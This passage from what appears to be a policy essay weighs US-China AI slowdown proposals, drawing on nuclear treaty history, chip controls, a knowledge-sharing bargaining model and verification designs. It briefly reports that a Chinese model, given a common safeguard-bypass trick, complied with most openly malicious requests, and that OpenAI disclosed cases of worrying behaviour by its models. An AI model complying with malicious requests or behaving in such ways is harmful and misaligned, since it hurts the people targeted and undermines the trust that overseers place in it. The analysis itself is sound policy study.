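The plan that Amodei published on 12 September 2026 differs from these because it would slow American companies too, so it is not a pure one-sided halt. It has three steps, which he did not insist on taking strictly in order:

- Each company developing frontier AI gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
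- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can and with attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei also argued that the American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). To protect the lead, he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling, remote access and distillation.

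Under the plan, each month that the controls delay China gives American companies another month to spend on safety without falling behind. The present lead of six to nine months is too short for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be roughly enough. Most of that time would come from delaying China against its will, and the plan offers China no payment and no date or condition for ending the controls.

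In his November essay, Amodei again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on chip exports. The new material in the essay was mostly about American companies. He proposed letting the government block dangerous training or releases, and making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait, and it delayed one large training run by six weeks.

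Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have estimated how much time these measures would gain. In their model, a wait of 60 to 90 days postpones the full automation of AI research by about two months. The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These estimates are very uncertain, but if they are even roughly right, the proposed American slowdown would use up only part of the lead over China, and Beijing would have little reason to see it as a concession that it should reciprocate.

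### A cap on both countries

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would all stop the largest training runs. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers had already used well over ten times that amount to train leading models. Members would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer, and inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them.

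The same rules would apply to both countries from the start, and people could keep using existing AI systems. The draft concedes that the United States would give up its lead by joining. American companies have more chips than their Chinese competitors but could no longer use those chips to train larger models.

| Proposal | What the United States does | What China does | Order | End of the difference |
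|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Continues without limits | Continues with fewer and weaker chips | In force now, without agreement | No date or condition |
| Aschenbrenner | Wins a clear lead, then shares benefits and promises not to interfere | Gives up its own superintelligence | American lead, then the offer | None |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Extends its lead to 12–24 months | Continues under tighter controls, joins safety talks if willing | American lead, with talks alongside | No date or condition |
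| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Slows down by no more than its lead | Continues under tighter controls, later coordinates on safety | American slowdown can start at once | No date or condition |
| Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager | Keeps advanced AI under rules on its use | The same, or gives it up, depending on its class | Both classes join one regime | No fixed date |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Stops large training runs | Stops large training runs | Both together | Same rules from the start |

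Of the plans in the table, only Aschenbrenner's clearly calls for China to stop while the United States continues, and the request would come only after an American victory. The institute's draft avoids the problem of who goes first, but would be much harder to get through Congress. Under the draft, China would have the same obligations as the United States, which answers the Senate's objection to the Kyoto Protocol, but senators would have to give up an advantage their country already has.

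### The case for keeping the lead

The first argument for an American lead is that safety work takes time, and a company is reluctant to spend that time when a competitor is close behind. Anthropic warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper precautions and make governments afraid to regulate them.

The argument is stronger if Chinese developers are less careful. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. American government testers found that, with a common trick for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese laboratories also often release models for anyone to download, which lets users remove the safeguards. Publishing evaluations and refusing malicious requests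 are only a partial guide to whether a company could keep control of a much more powerful system. American companies have also had serious failures, and Amodei gave an incident at OpenAI as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

Fear of authoritarian control is a different argument, and would apply even if all AI were safe. Rulers have always needed police, soldiers and censors, some of whom may refuse orders, and powerful AI could do much of their work. Anthropic points to automated surveillance in Xinjiang and says that the Chinese army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is a serious reason not to want China's government to build such systems first. But it gives the United States no reason to let China catch up while the Communist Party is in power, so an American leader who found it convincing would find it hard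 to promise that the restrictions were temporary.

The remaining argument is about bargaining strength. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead gives Washington "significant leverage" to win Chinese cooperation on AI governance and trade. The earlier numerical example, in which the rival needed trust of 0.5, shows when this could work. Suppose that chip controls halve the rival's chances of winning, from 30% to 15% if it refuses the deal and from 10% to 5% if it stops and the leader cheats. If the leader still offers a deal worth 0.5, the trust needed falls to

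(0.15 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) ≈ 0.22.

If the leader uses its greater strength to halve the offer as well, the rival again needs trust of (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.5. A larger lead makes agreement easier only if the leader doesn't use all of it to get better terms.

The Washington Naval Treaty is an example of this kind of leverage, but the United States also scrapped some of its own ships and agreed not to fortify its western Pacific bases further. Anthropic's paper explains how the United States could gain a comparable advantage, but not what the country would give up in a settlement.

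### Beijing's reply

Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry had called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan observed that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. That was unfair in one sense, since Amodei does not speak for the government. But Washington already restricted chips, and two months later it also restricted remote access to them, as he had asked. There is no sign that his essay caused the new rule, but officials in Beijing could easily see the two as parts of one policy.

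The *Global Times* also interviewed three Chinese researchers, who complained that Amodei was asking China to cooperate while trying to contain it. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, said Amodei accepted that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation but sought to widen the American lead by restricting chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

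A state-run newspaper chose these researchers, so their agreement is weak evidence of Chinese opinion. But Xiang's complaint about the plan is correct. Amodei could rightly reply that the United States also negotiated with the Soviet Union while restricting its access to technology, but in SALT I and the INF Treaty Washington accepted limits on its own weapons in exchange for limits on Soviet weapons. It did not ask Moscow to cooperate in a slowdown whose length depended on how far behind the Soviet Union was.

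The Chinese replies objected mainly to the restrictions and the motives behind them, so they don't show whether China would slow down under a limit that applied to both countries. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They still want the United States to use threats, but to encourage a mutual deal. Unlike the present controls, a slowdown on both sides would give China something to gain by complying.

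### American critics from both directions

Some American critics think Amodei is too hostile to China. Shultz, a journalist, objects that Amodei implied without evidence that Chinese developers were unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that he credited American companies with care they had not shown. OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrated it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in the best models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter, and how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants.

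Bauschard's doubt about small advantages is reasonable for today's models but less convincing if AI takes over AI research, because a lead of a few months could then grow quickly. His question about China's reaction also becomes more pressing in that case, because Beijing would have more reason to take risks to prevent an American lead if it believed that even a short one could become permanent.

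Lifland criticises Amodei for not wanting to slow AI development enough. He thinks that making the risk very low would take many years, far longer than any American lead over China would last, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would look for ways to slow China only if talks failed, whereas Anthropic's paper puts the American lead first.

Much of this dispute depends on how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely, which nobody knows. If one or two years are enough, its lead and its chip controls might give the United States that time without China's consent. If it takes ten years, no plausible lead is long enough, and the controls could do harm by making an agreement harder to reach. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" but agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable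 precautions now.

Other Americans oppose any slowdown at home. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he worried Americans might end up under the power of Chinese AI if the United States paused and China did not. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, approved of the Trump administration's view that "America must win the AI race with China" and called for stronger export rules and tighter enforcement. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on a speech by Bessent.

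Vance's objection applies more to a long American pause than to Amodei's plan, since Amodei would end the slowdown before China caught up. It still partly applies to the plan, because nobody can measure the lead precisely. If American officials believe they are eight months ahead but are really three months ahead, a slowdown they consider safe could put China in front. Chinese officials could likewise think they are further behind than they are. An administration that wants no slowdown and keeps the chip controls has in effect chosen the arrangement that offers China least, because American developers would use the whole lead to get further ahead.

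### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's first essay. He and Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The two governments published almost identical accounts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The Chinese statement referred to AI, but the White House said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

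On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue came with no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

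The new rule on remote access to chips came out on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. Three days later he met Xi in Shenzhen for about an hour. The meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This goes further than Xi's agreement with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

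BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but it is a brief item on a news aggregator and does not say what the guardrails are. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the Shenzhen meetings, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. There seems to be no public account of a separate session of the AI dialogue in November, so the military understanding is the clearest result of that month's talks.

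Everything the two presidents are known to have agreed on AI applies equally to both countries and requires little of either. Washington has imposed the unequal measures on its own. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, but said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

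## What could make a first stop acceptable in AI

North Korea could risk stopping first in 1994 because it could restart from nearly the same place. A country that stopped developing AI for even one year would probably restart much further behind its rival. To make a first stop acceptable, the leading country would have to limit how far it pulls ahead while the rival waits, or compensate the rival with something that keeps its value if the deal breaks down.

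### Why nuclear weapons are a poor guide

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for its lessons about AI, but they also list the ways the comparison fails. The most important one for the order of steps is that AI has no obvious point after which further advances add little, whereas a country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from building more warheads.

That plateau made being late less dangerous. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States and had far fewer weapons for years afterwards, but it eventually had enough to deter an American attack. A Soviet government that had stopped in 1946 and restarted in 1951 could have expected to build a deterrent too, some years later. Nobody knows whether AI has a level at which a latecomer would be equally safe.

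A country that stopped developing AI would also lose benefits from the first day. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) points out that a country gains very little from having almost built a bomb, whereas each advance in AI brings some commercial or military benefit. In the 1940s the economic value of nuclear technology was unclear, while companies already use AI all over the world. The rival would therefore give up income as well as a possible weapon, and would want more in return.

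Private companies do most AI development, so a government that promises to slow down has to bind several competing firms. In his exchange with Singer, Leicht warns that if one major developer defects, the risk remains almost as high. Nuclear programmes were easier to monitor from outside than AI development is, because tests and missile deployments are hard to hide. Governments negotiated over the bomb after it had destroyed two cities, while the worst dangers of AI are still partly theoretical.

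Some of the differences between the early Cold War and today favour agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers had less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and knew more about each other. They wrote in 2021, before the main American chip controls, and their view of the powers' interests now looks optimistic.

### How fast a halted country falls behind

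METR, an American research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

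A leader that continues for a year at this rate multiplies its horizon by

2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10.

Suppose the leader starts at 27 hours and the rival at 9. At the present rate, this threefold gap equals a lead of roughly six months. If the rival stops developing for a year, the leader reaches about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and the gap grows to thirtyfold.

| Length of the rival's halt | Growth in the leader's horizon | Gap at the end, if threefold at the start |
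|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 3.6 |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 5.3 |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 9.5 |
| 12 months | 10 times | 30 |
| 24 months | 100 times | 300 |

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the leader's growth over a year between eightfold and thirteenfold. An error in the horizons would matter less here, since it would probably affect both countries' models in the same way.

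The value of a longer horizon is much less certain. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. A thirtyfold gap on METR's measure could therefore mean a much smaller gap in research and an even smaller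 one in military strength.

The leader could also speed up. A METR study of Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI systems doing AI research probably accounted for most of the speedup. If the present rate doubled again, the leader's horizon would grow a hundredfold in a year.

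A rival that stopped frontier development could still advance by distilling American models or stealing American research. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by these methods. But an agreement to stop frontier development would presumably forbid copying too, so a rival that kept its word would fall behind faster than one that kept copying.

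Even with these doubts, the table shows why the old timetables do not suit AI. The stages of the Baruch Plan and the inspections in North Korea would each have taken years. To keep the leader from gaining more than about 20% per stage, each stage of an AI agreement could last no more than a month.

### Paying with knowledge instead of money

Stafford and Trager's paper, a preliminary draft, describes a deal in which the leader does not pull away at all. It shares its older discoveries, and in return the rival does no research of its own. They work this out in a model of two states, which start with different amounts of AI knowledge. Each period goes as follows:

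- Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
- A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. It also causes a failure, such as an accident, with probability φ. Each failure costs both states λ, whoever caused it.
- Any discovery that extends the frontier has a probability θ of producing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither state knows in advance which discovery will do it.
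- If the race continues, the state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

Each unit of knowledge is worth α per period. The states split this value if both have the unit, and the leader gets all of it if only the leader does. The state that reaches transformative AI first receives τ in every later period, and the other loses κ.

If α is 1 and the leader has five units of knowledge to the rival's three, each gets 1.5 from the three they share, and the leader gets 2 more from the two only it has, for a total of 3.5. The leader then makes a sixth discovery. If it shares nothing, it gets 4.5 and the rival still gets 1.5. If it shares the fourth unit with the rival, it gets 4 and the rival gets 2. Sharing lowers the leader's payoff by half a point per period, and the rival is still two units behind.

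Under the deal, the leader makes such a transfer after every discovery except the last, which it keeps. If the leader fails to share or the rival does any research, the deal ends and both go back to pursuing their own interests, which usually means racing.

The leader accepts because it is then certain to reach transformative AI first, and because only one state risks accidents. The rival accepts because it receives a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. It gives up its chance of winning, but it can resume the race no further behind than when it stopped, so p′ stays close to p in the earlier acceptance condition.

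Money does not have this effect. While the rival takes payments and does no research, the leader moves further ahead and has less to fear from a new race, so it is willing to pay less. Eventually the rival may be so far behind that it would not race even without the money, and the leader can stop paying. The rival can foresee this and would restart its research while it still had a chance. The leader would expect that and stop paying earlier, and the same reasoning rules out every payment back to the first. A single large payment at the start fails too, because the rival can keep the money and continue its research.

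Stafford and Trager find cases in which payments work, including some in which only payments work. If discoveries are rare, the leader won't be able to stop paying for a long time, so the rival prefers to keep collecting the payments. Sharing works where payments fail if discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

### A gap neither too small nor too large

In the model, if ordinary advances in AI are worth little, a deal is easiest when the rival is far behind, because a rival with little hope of winning then has no other reason to do research. This can also be true if accidents are very harmful, since the leader will then share knowledge even with a rival that is far behind to keep it from causing them.

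If ordinary advances are worth more, the rival will keep doing research however far behind it is, and the leader will share only if the rival could plausibly overtake it. The rival will stop only if it is not too close to winning. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". In one of their examples, the chance of a discovery is 40% per period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of ending the race. The payoff per period is −4 for losing and 1 for winning. A deal is possible only if the rival is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, the rival prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader does.

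Higher stakes can make a deal easier. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm of losing from 4 to 1 in their model, the rival became willing to stop whatever the gap between the two states, but no deal was possible because the leader no longer feared losing enough to share anything. If ordinary advances are worth too much, however, both states race whatever the gap.

China's position fits part of this description. It is close enough to worry Washington, discoveries come quickly, and both governments think the stakes are high. But ordinary advances in AI are already very valuable, perhaps too valuable for a deal to survive. A deal also requires a low chance that any one discovery ends the race, so that the rival can expect many transfers before the leader wins. If Mowshowitz is right that AI could begin to improve itself without human researchers in 2027, China would receive very little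 before the leader made the one discovery it was entitled to keep.

The deal also settles in advance who wins the race. Goldstein and Salib believe that Beijing will never accept permanent second place, and under this deal the state in second place would be worse off in every later period. The leader could promise to share the benefits of transformative AI, but in Stafford and Trager's model states have no further moves after the race ends, so nothing would enforce that promise.

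### What imperfect monitoring changes

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this for one side at a time.

In one version of the model, the rival can do research in secret. It can't use anything the leader has not yet shared, because open use would reveal the research, as would an accident. If the rival would gain by cheating, the leader refuses to share in the first place. But when transformative AI is far off, or when accidents are likely or very harmful, the rival loses more than it gains from secret research, even though the leader cannot observe it.

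In the other version, the rival cannot tell whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader has to hand over one unit of knowledge on a fixed schedule. This can work, again if the race is likely to be long and the value of each discovery is moderate. But the deal may collapse by accident, because a leader that has had a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share when a transfer is due, and the rival cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

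These results are more encouraging than the usual view that nothing is possible without full inspection, but they do not cover the situation the United States and China would face, in which each side doubts what it can see of the other.

Real negotiators would also have to decide what counts as a unit of knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. If American companies released all research more than six months old, China would stay about six months behind, and the gap in the earlier table would remain roughly threefold instead of growing to thirtyfold. But China would need enough chips to use the research, so the present export controls would make it less valuable to China. The deal would also require Washington, which now tries to stop American AI knowledge from reaching China, to provide it in exchange for Chinese restraint.

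### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty support the idea?

Stafford and Trager offer the NPT as a real example of their bargain, with countries promised civilian nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. The two superpowers added most of that promise after other governments objected to their early drafts. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons today, but only nine have them.

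The historian Dane Swango, whose work Stafford and Trager discuss, disputes this reading. He argues that when the United States accepted the treaty in 1968, it had not committed itself to helping states that joined and was willing to help some that stayed out. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential for winning over the states that had to give something up, whatever Washington intended. They also cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that after India's nuclear test in 1974 most major suppliers made membership a condition of their help, and that this persuaded some states to join.

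Civilian nuclear technology probably helped persuade states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But for the states with the most to give up, such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden, American protection or their neighbours' restraint seems to have mattered more.

The strategic situation was also different. In the model, the leader shares knowledge because it might otherwise lose the race. By 1968 the nuclear powers had already won theirs, and they feared that more states would get the bomb. Stafford and Trager regard this as a simpler version of the same problem, but in their model a state that loses the race gets nothing from continuing, whereas a country that builds the bomb twenty years late still gains a deterrent. The treaty therefore supports the claim that states will trade restraint for technology more strongly than the claim that a close rival will do so in the middle of a race.

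Nuclear history also supports the objection that sharing knowledge helps cheaters. Several studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek or acquire weapons. But one of them also found that joining the NPT made a state less likely to start a weapons programme, so the combined effect of help and membership is hard to judge.

This problem is probably worse in AI. A reactor built for electricity can't yield a bomb without further plants, but a method that makes a medical model more capable may work just as well for a military one. Sharing such methods would let an honest rival restart from a strong position if the deal collapsed, but it would also let a dishonest rival do so. The leader could share less, perhaps only methods for making AI safer or for specialised uses such as drug discovery. That would lower the leader's risk,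 but leave the rival further behind if the leader broke the deal.

### Can the leader afford to go first?

The rival risks least if the leader slows down before asking for anything. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe several ways in which the US government could require this of American companies:

- A temporary pause, enforced by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
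- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish, which would leave at most 5% for everything else.
- A rule that companies may use AI to automate AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- A limit on the risk that each company may run, which independent assessors would enforce.

They think the government could start now with little preparation, though preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective. They also expect an American slowdown to slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced research to steal.

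The obvious danger is that China catches up. Parrack's answer rests on the ninefold American advantage in compute, which is a lead of several years. Parrack gives a leading American laboratory about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If both have equally capable models, the American laboratory's research is only about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. It could match its competitor's speed with about 29% of its research compute (1 / 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

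Parrack also considers the compute left over after research. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much for running AI across the economy and the armed forces. This assumes a single American research effort. The lead would still be large, at 14 to 1, if four American laboratories each used as much compute for research as all of China. With a single research effort, it would be 13 to 1 if the United States had only seven times China's compute, as Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency.

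Parrack raises three objections to the argument. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If four American laboratories split the national total equally, each would have 2.25 times the compute of a pooled Chinese project. By the same rule of thumb, each would still do research about 1.5 times as fast as the Chinese project, rather than 1.9 times.

Export controls might also fail, which is more serious because everything else depends on the compute ratio. An American slowdown that lasted many years would give China time to build its own chips. Finally, the United States might lose its lead by mistake, for instance by underestimating a Chinese model. Auditors inside American companies could not prevent that, because they would not see Chinese progress. Slowing down in monthly stages would limit the damage, since Washington could reverse the slowdown if a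 Chinese model turned out better than expected.

Parrack makes a good case that the United States could tolerate a moderate slowdown now, but the same facts will not reassure Beijing. American research would slow while American companies and armed forces ran many times more AI than China could, and Washington would have a strong reason to keep the chip controls. A Chinese government might see this as a safer race rather than a first step towards ending it. To count as a concession, the slowdown would have to affect something China fears, such as military use or the research that would make the American lead permanent.

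### Freezes, small steps and shared access

If the United States and China froze development at current levels on the same day, China would stay about six months behind in models and much further behind in chips. China would probably ask for looser chip controls, just as Japan wanted a freeze on American bases in 1922. More chips would help China restart quickly if the United States cheated, which is also why Washington would dislike the idea. A freeze also depends on detecting cheating quickly, since each month of secret work would add about 20% to the length of tasks the cheating country's models could complete.

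Rivals could take turns cutting back in small steps instead of stopping all at once, because compute is easy to divide. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for research on new capabilities and 19% to serve customers. Under their proposal, the company would gradually reduce the research share to 19% and raise the customer share to 51%. They estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress caused by AI systems doing AI research) by about a year.

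Two governments could take turns making such a shift. Suppose American companies went first, from 64% to 50%, and gave China a month to match them. If research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures imply, the American companies' research would be about 12% slower. If China then did nothing, the companies would have lost three or four days of progress. China could go first with a similar loss, so the long argument over who moves first would matter much less.

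Small steps are easy to undo, as North Korea's freeze was. A company can switch its chips back to research. Later steps would also be harder, because each would take a larger share of the company's remaining research programme.

The leader could also compensate the rival with access to its AI. The United States could let Chinese hospitals, companies and universities use American models remotely, perhaps a generation behind the best, while keeping the models themselves on American computers. This is a form of benefit-sharing, which gives other countries part of what AI produces without changing the balance of power much. As with cash, the leader can cut off access at any time, and the rival's own ability to build AI does not grow in the meantime. Stafford and Trager mention this form of compensation only in passing.

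In return for a concession as large as ending its frontier programme, China would probably want a share of power, such as a vote on how the most advanced systems are built and used. A vote would be worth more than access to those systems if the leading country had to respect it, but a leader with a decisive advantage could ignore it. The arrangement would therefore have to be in place well before the leader gained that advantage, and China would need a practical way to stop the systems from running without its consent.

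An agreement could also let each side resume development at once if the other breaks the rules. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years'. At the present rate of progress, if one country had to wait while its opponent kept developing AI, the opponent's horizon would grow by almost 80% in three months and a hundredfold in two years. A right to resume at once would cut the delay to days, provided that the halted country had kept its chips and research teams together.

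The right to resume development does not make up for the progress the rival has already lost, so it protects the rival only if violations are detected quickly. It also makes false alarms dangerous. In Stafford and Trager's model, one violation ends the deal for good, which strongly deters cheating but is a poor rule for governments that will sometimes misread the evidence. A better rule might let each side only match the suspected violation until inspectors have reported.

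### What each side would have to see

Inspectors have to see enough to catch a violation without learning secrets unrelated to the agreement. How hard this is depends partly on the technology. The naval powers of 1922 could do without inspectors because battleships are easy to tell apart from cargo ships. Civilian and military nuclear plants are much harder to tell apart, but they are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector in a West German reactor learned little about the West German army.

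Anti-satellite weapons were harder to ban. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban in the late 1970s, but the talks produced no treaty. The Soviets wanted it to cover the American space shuttle, because a craft that can approach a satellite might be able to disable it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that a complete ban was impossible to verify and that close inspection would reveal too much about other American systems.

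AI has the same two problems. A data centre that trains a military model looks like one that trains a chatbot. An inspector who saw enough of the code to tell them apart would also see the company's most valuable secrets, and perhaps those of the armed forces that use its products. The designs differ a good deal in how much of this access they require.

| Design | What the rival has to check | What the leader has to check |
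|---|---|---|
| Both freeze | American companies train no stronger models, even unreleased ones | The same in China |
| Alternating steps | The share of American compute that goes to research | The same in China |
| Leader slows first | Published audits of American companies | Chinese progress, so that it can speed up in time |
| Shared knowledge | The leader hands over everything older than the agreed date | The rival does no frontier research |
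| Shared model access | The model is the one promised, without hidden limits | Nobody misuses the model or trains another on its outputs |
| Automatic resumption | Violations, within weeks | The same |

The most practical designs rely on measuring quantities instead of judging purposes. Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose regularly how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor to check the figures. The auditor would need records of how the chips were used, but probably not the details of each algorithm. It would still be hard to tell safety research from work on capabilities, so Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors.

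Publishing research suits competing American companies better than it suits two governments, because Washington would worry about what China could learn from it, unless Washington had decided to share knowledge as part of the deal. The two governments also haven't agreed on what the auditors should measure. Leicht notes that even American companies haven't settled whether a slower pace means a limit on capability, on research compute or on how resources are divided between new and existing models.

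Knowledge sharing is the hardest to verify. The leader would have to detect a secret research team, which may be small, and the rival would have to know whether the leader was withholding anything. Stafford and Trager think large-scale cheating would probably show up in hiring and equipment purchases. They also argue that a leader can gain little commercially from discoveries it keeps hidden. The second point is less reassuring now that companies use unreleased models to speed up their own research, because a hidden discovery can be valuable without becoming a product.

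Audits of American companies could begin without China's agreement and would give Washington practice in checking compute records. But an American auditor's report would not prove much to Beijing. China would want its own inspectors, or ones it had helped to choose, and the United States would expect the same in Chinese data centres. Until both governments allow that, they can safely exchange only steps small enough that neither would be badly hurt if the other cheated.
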